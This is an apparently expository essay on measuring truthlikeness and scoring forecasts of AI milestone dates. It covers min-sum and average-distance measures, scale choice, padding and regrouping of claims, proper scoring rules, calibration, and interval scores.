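Ilkka Niiniluoto's rival measure, called min-sum, combines two quantities. The smallest distance shows how near the claim came to being true. The sum of the distances grows with every possibility the claim leaves open, and faster for remote ones. In the form that Kuipers, in *A coherent trio of, distance and size based, measures*, gives it, the distance of a claim from the truth is

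γ × (smallest distance) + γ′ × (sum over the answers the claim allows ÷ sum over all answers),

where γ and γ′ are positive weights that add up to at most 1, and the smallest distance is a fraction of the largest possible gap. In the ten-year example that gap is nine years, and the distances of all ten years from 2031 add up to 25. Lower figures are better throughout:

| Report | True? | Average distance (years) | Smallest distance | Sum | Min-sum, equal weights | Min-sum, γ twice γ′ |
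|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2028 to 2032" | yes | 1.4 | 0 | 7 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| "2029" | no | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| "2028 to 2030" | no | 2.0 | 1 | 6 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| "2034 to 2036" | no | 4.0 | 3 | 12 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| "2027 to 2036" | yes | 2.5 | 0 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

(The weights are ½ and ½ in one min-sum column, and ⅔ and ⅓ in the other.)

All three scores distinguish "2028 to 2030" from "2034 to 2036", which the content formulas treated alike. They also rank "2029" above "2027 to 2036", which Popper's definition ruled out because under it no false claim is closer to the truth than an empty one. The false forecast was more useful here, since a reader who prepared for 2029 was only two years early and the full range gave no information.

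Average distance and min-sum rank "2034 to 2036" differently. By average distance, it is worse than saying nothing. By min-sum with equal weights, it is better because it narrows the range of possible years, but doubling the relative weight on the smallest distance makes it worse again. The same change of weights reverses the order of "2029" and "2028 to 2030". Min-sum therefore requires choosing a relative weight, which plays a role much like Levi's q or Dorst and Mandelkern's J.

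### Intervals

"2029" and "2028 to 2030" tie on average distance because an interval wholly to one side of the truth has the same average distance as its midpoint, whatever its width. For the same reason, "2027 to 2029" and "2028" are both three years out on average. The sum of the distances is the midpoint's distance multiplied by the number of years in the interval, so min-sum does penalize width.

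Philosophers worked on quantities and intervals through the 1980s because most scientific measurements take that form. Niiniluoto adapted his measure to continuous quantities, and Festa's *A Measure for the Distance Between an Interval Hypothesis and the Truth* (1986) covered intervals.

Average distance has a worse problem with intervals that contain the truth. "2031 to 2036" is true and correctly rules out four years, but its average distance is 2.5, the same as for the empty range. Adding 2030, a year in which the milestone did not arrive, improves it to about 2.3. Niiniluoto required that, among true claims, the one that rules out more should count as closer to the truth. Min-sum always meets this condition.

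The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers this defence of averaging. There are eight planets, and "between 10 and 20" seems closer to the truth than "20", although "20" rules out more. Putting "8 or" in front of both claims makes both true, and it would be odd if that small change made "8 or 20" the closer one. The argument is somewhat persuasive for claims with a gap in the middle, but much less so for "2031 to 2036", because a reader who accepts that forecast correctly learns that the event won't happen before 2031.

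Niiniluoto drew up thirteen conditions that a measure should satisfy, and his own measure, min-sum, came out best of those he compared. Kuipers objects that min-sum adds two unlike things, a distance and a ratio of sums, with weights that have no clear meaning. One of Kuipers' alternatives is to take 1 minus the smallest distance and divide by the number of answers the claim allows. That is simpler, but it rewards precision far too much for grading dates. If the outcome is 2031, "2036" scores 0.44 and "2031 to 2033" scores only 0.33.

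### Which report pays best

The table scores reports after the outcome is known. To see which reports a measure encourages, we need the score a forecaster expects beforehand. Niiniluoto brought the idea of an expected score into the study of truthlikeness.

Under the forecaster's original beliefs, the expected average distance is 1.34 years for "2029", 1.54 for "2028 to 2030" and 3.12 for "2027 to 2036". She should answer "2029", and no change in her beliefs would give her a reason to prefer a range. A range's expected distance is the mean of the expected distances of its years, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The year with the lowest expected distance overall is always her median.

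This removes the incentive to be vague but creates an incentive to bluff. Someone who knows nothing, and gives each year 10%, expects to miss by 3.3 years on average with the full range and by 2.5 with "2031", so they will publish a single year that looks exactly like an expert's forecast. Min-sum is less extreme. With equal weights, the original forecaster's best report is "2029 to 2030", which scores 0.092 (lower is better), compared with 0.096 for "2029" and 0.111 for "2028 to 2030".

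A full probability distribution would distinguish the expert from the bluffer, but philosophers dispute whether a score for distributions can reward closeness and remain proper. Mărginean (2026) defends a unified approach in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*.

### Miller's objection: close on what scale?

Miller followed his 1974 proof with an objection to the distance measures themselves. Define "minnesotan" weather as weather that is hot if and only if it is rainy, and "arizonan" weather as weather that is hot if and only if it is windy. Someone can now describe the same eight worlds in terms of hot, minnesotan and arizonan. The true state, hot, rainy and windy, becomes hot, minnesotan and arizonan. But the errors change:

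| Claim | Errors in the usual words | Same claim in the new words | Errors in the new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry and still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan and arizonan | 1 |

Logic alone gives no reason to prefer the old words to the new ones. The new words look contrived, but someone who grew up using them could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan" and find that equally contrived.

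The same problem arises with numbers, without any invented words. Niiniluoto (1982), in *Truthlikeness for Quantitative Statements*, repeats an old story about a horse worth 100 crowns, which one man valued at 10 and another at 1,000. Galileo judged the two estimates equally bad, since each was wrong by a factor of ten. A priest named Nozzolini thought the higher one was worse, because it was off by 900 crowns and the lower one by only 90.

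The error in a forecast date can be measured in years or in log-years, which compare waiting times by their ratio. The milestone in the example arrives five years after 2026, while a forecast of 2028 implies a wait of two years from that date and a forecast of 2036 implies a wait of ten. The 2028 forecast is closer in years, with an error of three rather than five, but the 2036 forecast is closer in log-years, because its wait is off by a factor of 2 rather than 2.5.

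Ratios also give different answers for accuracy and error rate, even though both describe the same result. Suppose an AI system gets 99% of a test right, after one forecaster predicted 97% and another predicted 99.9%. Measured by accuracy, both were wrong by a factor of less than 1.03, and 99.9% was closer. Measured by error rate, the true figure is 1% and the forecasts were 3% and 0.1%, so the first was wrong by a factor of three and the second by a factor of ten.

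Defenders of truthlikeness have two main replies. The first is that some properties are natural and others are not. On this view, heat and rain belong to the real structure of the world but "minnesotan" does not, and science can gradually find out which properties are which. The second reply, Tichý's, is that the two vocabularies describe different sets of possibilities. "Cold, rainy and windy" is close to the truth in one set and as far from it as possible in the other, so the supposed translations don't mean the same thing. *Verisimilitude Vindicated* also gives this reply and argues that Miller misunderstands translation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a drawback of Tichý's reply, which is that people who use different concepts may be unable to compare their theories unless some concepts really are better than others.

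Neither reply settles much for forecasts. An appeal to natural properties may rule out "minnesotan", but years and log-years are both ordinary ways to measure a wait. And "97% accurate" and "a 3% error rate" clearly mean the same thing. The forecast's purpose is a better guide. Someone renting an office until the milestone arrives loses money for every year the forecast is off, in either direction. Someone comparing forecasts that put the wait at months with forecasts that put it at decades may care more about ratios. The grader has to choose a measure and should tell forecasters which one before they answer.

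### Choosing a flattering scale

If the scale for measuring error hasn't been chosen before the outcome is known, the forecaster who answered "2036" can report the error as a ratio and the one who answered "2028" can report it in years, so that each scores better than the other on the scale they picked.

A subtler way to inflate a score is to choose a larger scale. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (Romero, 2026) scores a numerical claim as 1 minus the ratio of its error to some characteristic scale, with a minimum of zero. A five-year miss scores 0.5 on a scale of ten years and 0.95 on a scale of a hundred. The forecast is no better in the second case, but the larger scale lets someone report it as "95% accurate".

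Romero notes that changing the size of the scale can't reverse the order of two forecasts of a single quantity, though it can create ties at zero. It can reverse the order when scores are averaged over several quantities. Suppose one forecaster misses a date by one year and a test result by 8 points, while another misses by three years and 2 points. If ten years and 100 points each count as a total miss, their average scores are 0.91 and 0.84. If 20 points count as a total miss instead of 100, the averages are 0.75 and 0.80, and the second forecaster ranks higher. Romero advises justifying the scale by the purpose of the assessment before seeing which forecast it favours, and reporting whether the ranking holds under other reasonable scales.

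### Padding a scenario

Truthlikeness is especially attractive for scenarios, which make many claims. If a scenario makes 100 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.6%, but on average 95 will be true. Cevolani, in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, argues that a rational person can accept a claim that is probably false as long as it is close to the truth. By that standard, one wrong detail is not enough reason to reject a long, mostly accurate scenario.

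But when one error matters less, a report can make up for it with easy truths. In Romero's laboratory example, a report predicts a resistance of 10 ohms and the measured value is 100, so the prediction scores 0.1. The report also contains nine correct statements about marks on the specimen holder, each scoring 1. The average is now 0.91, although the important prediction is still wrong by a factor of ten. *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information* (2025) defines inaccuracy as the number of false parts divided by the total number of parts, which has the same weakness. A description with three errors in six parts has an inaccuracy of 0.5, and adding six true parts reduces it to 0.25.

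A forecaster could use the same trick in a scenario about AI by surrounding a bold prediction with statements that chip companies will announce new chips and legislators will hold hearings. Each statement that comes true raises the average closeness of the scenario's parts to the truth.

Romero's solution is to weight each claim's score by its relevance to the question and divide the sum by the total weight, so claims with zero weight have no effect. An earlier version of the theory divided by the number of claims, so irrelevant truths lowered the score. For example, adding one irrelevant statement to a claim worth 0.8 cut the score to 0.4. Romero's method doesn't, however, prevent padding with slightly relevant claims.

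The next table shows how several rules handle a scenario whose central claim scores 0.1 and whose added details are all true. The content row uses Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, assuming a crowd gave the central claim a 10% chance beforehand and each detail a 99% chance.

| Rule | Central claim alone | With 9 easy details | With 90 easy details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
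| Each detail has a tenth of the central claim's weight | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Claims weighted by content | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Details have zero weight | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lowest score of any relevant claim | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Weighting claims by content makes padding less effective, because an easy truth rules out little, but enough easy truths can still raise a score substantially. It also doesn't discourage padding with details that are surprising and true but irrelevant.

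Scoring a scenario by its lowest-scoring claim resists padding, because adding true claims can't raise the minimum. Romero suggests this rule for cases where every relevant part must meet some standard. It can rank forecasts quite differently from an average. If one scenario's two claims score 1 and 0.4 and another's both score 0.6, the first has the better average and the second the better minimum. Adding up the errors without dividing by the number of claims also resists padding, because true claims can't reduce the total. But both rules reward short scenarios. A new claim can only worsen the score or leave it unchanged, so a writer does best with one claim that is almost certain to be true. This brings back the vagueness that content measures were meant to discourage.

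Writers can also change an average by splitting or grouping claims. Romero points out that "exactly 240 ohms" is equivalent to "at least 240 ohms" and "at most 240 ohms" together. Likewise, "2029" is equivalent to "not before 2029" and "not after 2029" together. If the milestone arrives in 2031, "2029" is false, but "not before 2029" is true. Grouping matters if the grader takes averages of averages. With three claims that score 1, 0.5 and 0, averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives 0.375, while starting with the last two gives 0.625. A writer can therefore gain by putting all the mistakes in one chapter if the grader averages within chapters and then across them. Averaging all three claims at once gives 0.5 however the writer groups them.

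Tichý's and Niiniluoto's measures resist most of this if someone other than the forecaster lists the questions in advance. A detail that isn't on the list doesn't distinguish any of the possible worlds, so it gets no credit. When graders draw the claims from a published scenario such as *AI 2027*, its writers have in effect chosen the questions.

A fixed list of yes-or-no questions also penalizes omissions, which Romero's weights do not. Under those weights, a writer who deletes a wrong central claim and keeps a few marginally relevant truths gets a perfect score. With a fixed list, a wrong answer adds one step to the average distance from the truth and an unanswered question adds half a step, so deleting a wrong answer removes only half the penalty. A forecaster therefore improves her expected score by answering any question on which she thinks one answer is more likely than the other.

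## Theory: how probability scores pay for sharpness

A forecaster who gives a probability for every possible answer no longer has to choose how precise an answer to give. In the ten-year example, a reader can add the probabilities for individual years to get the probability of any range. The grader no longer needs a weight such as Levi's q or Dorst and Mandelkern's J, because a proper scoring rule sets the credit for every degree of precision at once.

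The logarithmic score gives the forecaster separate credit for a coarse claim and for refining it. If the milestone arrives in 2029, she scores ln 0.30, or −1.204. That is the sum of −0.198 for giving 82% to the years 2028 to 2031 and −1.006 for giving 2029 a 37% share of that 82%.

Suppose she publishes less than she believes, and the grader spreads each stated probability evenly over the years it covers and the remainder evenly over the other years. Her expected scores are:

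| Report | Expected log score | Loss from not reporting her beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole row | −1.87 | 0 |
| "82% on 2028 to 2031" | −1.93 | 0.06 |
| "70% on 2028 to 2030" | −1.96 | 0.09 |
| "30% on 2029" | −2.15 | 0.28 |
| 10% on every year | −2.30 | 0.43 |
| "99% on 2028 to 2031" | −2.30 | 0.43 |

A four-year range with an honest probability gives her 86% of the improvement in score from the flat forecast to the full one. The same range stated at 99% scores about the same as no forecast. For these beliefs, stating the right probability matters far more than giving separate figures for each year.

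How the possible answers are listed also matters less than it did for content measures. Adding ten years that everyone thinks impossible changes nobody's score. Dividing every year into months lowers everyone's score by 2.48 (the natural logarithm of 12), provided they all spread their probability evenly within each year.

### Entropy and divergence

The last column of the table comes from a short derivation. Let qᵢ be the forecaster's real probability for answer i and pᵢ the one she reports. Her expected log score is the sum of qᵢ ln pᵢ, which splits in two:

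Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ = Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ − Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The first sum on the right is minus the entropy of her beliefs. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is. It is zero for someone who is certain and 2.30 for someone who gives each of ten years a 10% probability. Hers is 1.87, regardless of what she reports.

The second sum is the divergence of her report from her beliefs. It is zero if she reports honestly and positive otherwise. The proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which implies that minus the divergence, Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), is at most Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ). That sum is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

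A forecaster who believes an event has probability q but reports p expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is the entropy and the second is the divergence. Every proper scoring rule splits this way, with its own entropy and divergence. If q is the true probability instead of her belief, the same formula gives her average penalty in the long run.

A proper rule rewards sharpness that reflects what the forecaster believes. Someone who honestly gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and a 50% chance of arriving in 2030 expects a score of −0.69, far better than the original forecaster's −1.87. If the original forecaster pretended to be that sure, her expected score would be minus infinity, because she puts half her probability outside those two years.

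But she can score well without adding any information. If she copies the crowd's probabilities from the ten-year example, her expected score is −1.92, slightly better than she would get for "82% on 2028 to 2031". Someone who knows nothing about AI could do the same. The score measures how good the published probabilities are, regardless of who worked them out, so platforms that want new information have to compare forecasters with the crowd.

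### Calibration and resolution

In the early 1970s the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the average Brier score after the outcomes are known. The grader sorts the questions into groups by the probability the forecaster gave. Let nₖ be the number of questions on which she said pₖ, oₖ the share of those that turned out "yes", o the overall share of "yes", and N the number of questions. Then

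average Brier = Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²/N − Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)²/N + o(1 − o).

The first term is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. The third depends only on the questions.

Suppose three people forecast 100 events, half of which happen. The evidence divides the events into 50 promising cases, of which 40 happen, and 50 unpromising ones, of which 10 happen. Ada ignores the evidence, Ben reads it correctly, and Cara reads it correctly but exaggerates:

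| Forecaster | Says | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cara | 95% or 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |

Cara is the sharpest of the three, but she has no more resolution than Ben. For a calibrated forecaster, resolution is how far her probabilities spread out from the overall rate, so greater sharpness means a better score. When forecasts are miscalibrated, greater sharpness doesn't necessarily mean more resolution or a better score.

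Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated, and forecasters still use this standard. Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025) apply it in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* and note that a forecast with all its probability on one value would be perfectly sharp but probably badly calibrated.

Turning the maxim into a contest won by the sharpest forecaster who passes a calibration check would be risky. Gneiting and colleagues prove that a forecaster can pass the standard check and still be sharper, on average, than someone who knows the true chances. In a version of their construction, the true variance alternates between 1 and 0.0625, while the forecaster states variances of about 0.63 and 0.16. These forecasts are too narrow on the uncertain occasions and too wide on the others, and the errors cancel in the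 check. The stated variances average 0.39, while the true ones average 0.53. A strictly proper score would still put the person who knows the true chances ahead in the long run.

It also separates forecasters whom the check doesn't distinguish. In the weather simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the forecaster who knew the state of the atmosphere had an average log penalty of 1.41, and the one who always forecast the long-run climate had 1.75.

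### Why more information pays

Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove a general version of this result in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting*. Suppose one forecaster knows everything another knows and perhaps more, and both report exactly the probabilities that their information supports. Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the better-informed forecaster's expected score is at least as good as the other's. Their expected scores are equal only if the extra information never changes the forecast.

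A better-informed forecaster can expect to score at least as well as a less-informed one. She could always issue the other's forecast, and under a proper scoring rule she never expects to gain by doing so. In the ten-year example, an insider who learns whether the milestone will arrive by the end of 2029, but otherwise shares the forecaster's beliefs, can expect a log score of −1.18 instead of −1.87.

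Holzmann and Eulert apply the theorem to banks, which forecast a loss that they should exceed on, say, only 1% of days. A bank can pass a check on how often its losses exceed the forecast whether it uses the same long-run figure every day or updates the figure with the latest data. A suitable score favours the bank that updates, unless the data never change its forecast.

The theorem holds only on average, so the better-informed forecaster can still score worse on a particular question. It doesn't rank two forecasters who each know something the other doesn't. It also assumes that both draw the right conclusions from what they know, which real forecasters and language models often fail to do.

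### Comparing forecasters who are both miscalibrated

Ada is calibrated and Cara isn't, but Cara has the better Brier score. Whether a reader should prefer Cara depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs $50 and prevents a $100 loss if the event happens. With Ada's 50% forecast, the reader loses $50 on average whether or not he takes the precaution. With Cara's forecasts, he takes it only when she gives the event a high probability, and his average loss is $35.

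If the precaution now costs $6, Ada's reader always takes it and loses $6. Cara's reader skips it whenever she says 5%, but the event happens in 20% of those cases. His average loss is $13, so he would have been better off with a forecaster who ignored the evidence.

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) measure this in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* They define the informativeness gap between two forecasters as the largest advantage one gives over the other in any decision, for a reader who takes the probabilities at face value. To make decisions comparable, they require that no action's payoff differ by more than 1 between the two outcomes. By their formula, the gap is 0.30 in Cara's favour and 0.15 in Ada's. If the gap in one forecaster's favour were zero, the other would be at least as good for every such reader.

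A miscalibrated forecaster can be at least as useful as a calibrated one for every decision. In an example from Feng and colleagues, one predictor always gives a 50% chance of rain, which is the true long-run rate. Another correctly gives 0% or 100% on 99% of days. On the remaining days, it gives 49% when the true chance is 51%, or the reverse. The second predictor is slightly miscalibrated, but it is never worse than the first for any decision.

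The measure handles only yes-or-no outcomes. Because it records the largest advantage, its value can depend on a decision that no actual reader faces. A grader who knows which decisions the readers face would do better to use those.

### Credit for near misses

The log score depends only on the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose an AI milestone arrives in 2031. One forecaster gave 10% to 2031 and 90% to 2030, and another gave 10% to 2031 and 90% to 2036. Both score −2.30, although the first forecaster's favored year was off by one year and the second's by five.

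The ranked probability score distinguishes between the two forecasters. It splits the question into a series of yes-or-no questions ("by the end of 2027?", "by the end of 2028?" and so on) and adds up the Brier penalties. The forecaster who favoured 2030 was badly wrong only about "by the end of 2030" and gets a penalty of 0.81. The one who favoured 2036 was equally wrong about five dates and gets 4.05. The total is proper because each Brier penalty is proper.

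For quantities that vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral, the continuous ranked probability score or CRPS. Let F(y) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most y, and let x be the actual outcome. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy,

where the bracket 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 if y is at least x and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and colleagues give an equivalent formula:

CRPS = E|X − x| − ½ E|X − X′|,

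where X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and E means the average.

The first part is the average distance from the truth, which Tichý and Oddie proposed as a measure for claims. Used alone, it encouraged bluffing. The second part removes that incentive by subtracting half the average gap between two draws from the forecast. With both parts, someone who gives every year 10% expects a penalty of 1.65 for reporting those probabilities and 2.5 for reporting "2031, certain".

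The original forecaster's expected results under the two rules are:

| Report | Log score (higher is better) | Ranked probability score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole row | −1.87 | 0.97 |
| "82% on 2028 to 2031" | −1.93 | 0.99 |
| "2029, certain" | minus infinity | 1.34 |
| 10% on every year | −2.30 | 1.47 |

Both rules give an honest forecast the best expected score, but they treat false certainty very differently. Under the ranked probability score, a forecaster who claims to be certain of the year she thinks most likely has a smaller expected penalty than if she says nothing.

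The CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, and for a single-value forecast it equals the size of the error. The choice between years and log-years therefore matters again. The penalty becomes infinite if a forecaster gives any probability to "never", unless the grader sets a final date.

### The dispute over closeness

Philosophers disagree about whether the accuracy of a set of probabilities should depend on how close the possible answers are to the truth. In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie argues that it must, and that this is incompatible with properness. He relies on a principle he calls Proximity. According to this principle, a forecast can't become less accurate if all its probability is moved to the answer closest to the truth among those to which it already gave some probability.

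Suppose the milestone arrives in 2031. One forecaster was certain of 2030, and another gave 50% each to 2030 and 2032. Every year they named is one year off, so by Proximity the certain forecast is at least as accurate as the split one. But the ranked probability score penalizes the certain forecast by 1 and the split forecast by only 0.5.

Oddie proves that the conflict is general for rules that add up bounded penalties over statements, even if some statements count more than others. The key step is that under any such proper rule, 50% confidence in a falsehood receives less than half the penalty of certainty in it (0.25 versus 1 under the Brier score). Splitting belief between two falsehoods therefore reduces the penalty. Unbounded penalties don't remove the conflict, since the log score gives everyone who was certain of a wrong answer the same infinite penalty, however close that answer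 was to the truth.

Schoenfield (2022) replies in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* that Proximity is too strong, because someone can value closeness and also value not being too sure of any one falsehood. She shows that the Brier score on statements of the form "at most n", which is effectively the ranked probability score, satisfies a weaker condition. Under this condition, if two forecasts differ only by swapping the probabilities of two answers on the same side of the truth, the one that gives the closer answer more probability scores better.

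Schoenfield admits that swapping probabilities between years on opposite sides of the true one can have the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster gives 91% to 2029, 5% to 2030, 3% to 2032 and 1% to 2033, and the milestone arrives in 2031. Her penalty is 1.75. If she swaps the probabilities for 2030 and 2033, she moves 4 percentage points from one year away from the truth to two years away, but her penalty falls to 1.68. The swap slightly reduces her very large error about "by the end of 2030", and squaring gives more weight to reductions in large errors.

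Her defence of this feature is practical. If a reader gives probability x to a false statement and may be offered a bet on it at any odds, with all odds equally likely, the expected loss is x²/2. The expected loss is therefore 1/2 for being certain of one falsehood, but only 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 for giving 50% to each of two. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, also rejects Proximity, because a person who becomes certain of a false answer has overcommitted, even if that answer is among the closest to the truth. He would let the interests of the forecaster or the grader decide which statements count most.

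McCutcheon (2023) showed in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* that a strictly proper rule can reward closeness to the truth for any finite list of answers and any distances between them. The grader merges each pair of answers in turn, takes the log score on the shortened list, and adds up the scores, giving closer pairs more weight. Probability near the truth then gets more credit than probability far away, as long as the forecast gives the truth some probability.

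These replies are persuasive for grading forecasts. Proximity would require a score to treat "certainly 2030" as at least as good as an even split between 2030 and 2032, yet a reader who trusted the certain forecast would have planned entirely around a deadline that passed without the milestone. But a proper rule that rewards closeness can't reward only closeness.

### Proper rules that disagree

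If one forecaster reports the true chances, every strictly proper rule puts her first in the long run. Properness doesn't say how to rank the others. Here are three forecasts for a milestone that arrives in 2029:

| Forecast | Log (higher is better) | Brier, summed over all ten years (lower is better) | Ranked probability score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% on 2029, 65% on 2036 | −1.05 | 0.85 | 2.96 |
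| 30% on 2029, the rest spread evenly | −1.20 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 25% on 2029, 75% on 2030 | −1.39 | 1.13 | 0.56 |

Each rule has a different winner, and the log score and the ranked probability score put the three in opposite orders.

More data won't necessarily settle which of two forecasters is better. Suppose an accident happens in 1% of cases, and one forecaster always says 0.01% while another always says 5%. The first has a lower average Brier penalty (0.0100 against 0.0115), but the second has a higher average log score (−0.081 against −0.092). A reader who can insure against a $100 loss from the accident for 50 cents should buy the insurance, and only the 5% forecast would lead him to buy it. If the insurance costs $3, he should refuse it, and only the 0.01% forecast would lead him to refuse.

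Some philosophers have tried to show that one scoring rule is right. Fallis and Lewis, whose argument Dunn discusses, imagine someone who assigns three hypotheses probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The first is true. An experiment correctly rules out the third, and the probabilities become 33%, 67% and 0%. The log score improves from −1.39 to −1.10, but the Brier penalty rises from 0.875 to 0.889. Fallis and Lewis object to the Brier result on the grounds that eliminating a false hypothesis shouldn't make anyone less accurate.

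Dunn answers that true evidence can mislead. In his example, three statements are all true, but someone gives 80% probability to only the first being false. When she learns that the first is true, she moves most of that probability to the hypothesis that the other two are false. Her probability for each of those two statements falls from 81% to 3%. Her log score over the complete hypotheses still improves, because her probability that all three statements are true rises from 0.3% to 1.6%. Dunn concludes that this form of the log score misses something, but he doesn't claim that any one proper rule is best.

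Statisticians often recommend using several proper scoring rules. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, point out that nobody knows the true distribution in practice, and that properness doesn't generally guarantee how a rule will rank forecasts that only approximate it. But unless the grader announces the rules in advance and reports all the results, each of the three forecasters in the table can name a proper scoring rule under which their forecast was best.

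## Theory: scoring rules for intervals and sets

An interval is easier to report than a full distribution, but it gives the grader less information. A forecaster can meet any coverage target by mixing infinite intervals with absurd ones that are sure to miss, so the grader must penalize width, but several natural penalties reward useless reports.

### Charges for width that backfire

Engineers who forecast wind power and electricity demand have often used the coverage-width criterion. Let W be the average width of a forecaster's intervals as a share of the range of outcomes, C their coverage and T the target. If coverage reaches the target, the score is simply W, and lower is better. If it falls short, the score is

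W × (1 + exp(η(T − C))),

where η sets how harsh the penalty is. With η = 50, a target of 90% and no coverage at all, the multiplier is about 3.5 × 10¹⁹. But Pierre Pinson and Julija Tastu pointed out in 2014 that any multiple of zero is still zero. A forecaster whose honest intervals span 30% of the range scores 0.30, while one who always names a single point scores 0, the best possible result, even if she is never right. Adding the penalty to the width instead of multiplying removes this flaw.

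Another approach is to give a point for containing the outcome and subtract a fixed price for each unit of width. George Casella, Jiunn Hwang and Christian Robert described a paradox in this rule in 1993. Suppose the price is 0.1 points per year and the forecaster's beliefs about a date follow a bell curve. She should extend her interval only while each extra year adds more than 10 percentage points of probability. Her best interval depends on how uncertain she is:

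| Standard deviation of her beliefs | Width of her best interval |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 4.7 years |
| 3 years | 4.5 years |
| 4 years | 0 |

At four years her probability is so thinly spread that no stretch of time is worth its price, so she does best by reporting an empty set or a single instant. The rule makes the most uncertain forecaster give the narrowest answer. (Levi's additive rule charges for width in the same way, but his cap on q keeps the price low enough that a contradiction never beats the full range.)

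### Mixing wide and narrow intervals

To compare intervals, machine learning researchers usually check that coverage reaches the target, then prefer the shorter average length. In *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how to game this comparison. Conformal prediction methods use a model's errors on past cases to make its intervals just wide enough to cover a chosen share of outcomes.

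In their example, 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years", which gives 60% coverage. Bob tells three quarters of his patients, chosen at random, "zero to five years" and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. His coverage is also 60% (0.75 × 80%), but his intervals average only 3.75 years. By the usual standard Bob is the better forecaster, although he gives a quarter of his patients a worthless answer.

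The trick works here because the fifth year adds 20 percentage points of coverage, while the first four add an average of 15 each. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the prediction, each extra unit of width adds less coverage than the one before, so mixing makes the average interval longer. Min and colleagues tried the trick on ten datasets after deliberately biasing the data, which tends to create the conditions in which it helps. It shortened the average interval in nine of them, by at most about 5%, while keeping coverage at about 90%.

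They propose a check called interval stability, which runs a method repeatedly on the same case and measures how much the interval's width varies. Bob would fail it. But any method that always gives the same answer to the same question passes, and a forecaster can exploit average width without randomness.

Suppose half of a forecaster's questions are easy, with a standard deviation of one year, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of ten. Honest 80% intervals have an average width of 14.1 years. If she instead gives 98% intervals on the easy questions and 62% intervals on the hard ones, but labels them all "80%", her overall coverage is still 80% and the average width falls to 11.1 years. The reduction comes from the hard questions, where each point of coverage requires more width and readers most need to know how uncertain she is.

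### The interval score

Robert Winkler proposed a better rule in 1972. For an interval from a to b that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty is

(b − a) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval).

The second term is zero if the interval contains the outcome. For an 80% interval α is 0.2, so each year of miss costs as much as ten years of width. In the ten-year example, the forecaster can expect these penalties:

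| Report | Width | Average miss | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2029" | 0 | 1.34 | 13.4 |
| "2028 to 2030" | 2 | 0.64 | 8.4 |
| "2028 to 2031" | 3 | 0.38 | 6.8 |
| "2028 to 2032" | 4 | 0.24 | 6.4 |
| "2027 to 2036" | 9 | 0 | 9.0 |

"2028 to 2032" comes first because moving either end would increase the expected penalty. Extending the upper end by one year adds 1 to the penalty for width and subtracts 10 from the penalty for a miss if the outcome falls beyond the old endpoint. The forecaster thinks there is a 14% chance that the milestone will arrive after 2031, so moving the end from 2031 to 2032 subtracts 1.4 on average, which is more than the 1 it adds. The chance of an arrival after 2032 is only 8%, so another year would subtract 0.8 and add 1. She should stop where the chance of a later outcome falls to α/2, or 10%, and the same reasoning applies at the lower end.

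The best report therefore runs from her 10% quantile to her 90% quantile. The outcome has at most a 10% chance of falling below a 10% quantile and at least a 10% chance of falling at or below it. Statisticians call the reported interval equal-tailed because it is meant to leave the same probability on each side.

The interval score avoids the paradox that arises with a fixed penalty for a miss, because its penalty grows with distance. Under a bell curve, the best 80% interval always extends 1.28 standard deviations each side of the mean, so more uncertain forecasters give wider intervals. The score also discourages bluffing. A forecaster who assigns 10% to every year expects a penalty of 9 for giving the full range and 19 for copying "2028 to 2031". Mixing 98% and 62% intervals across easy and hard questions also worsens the score, with an average penalty of 21.6, against 19.3 for honest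 intervals.

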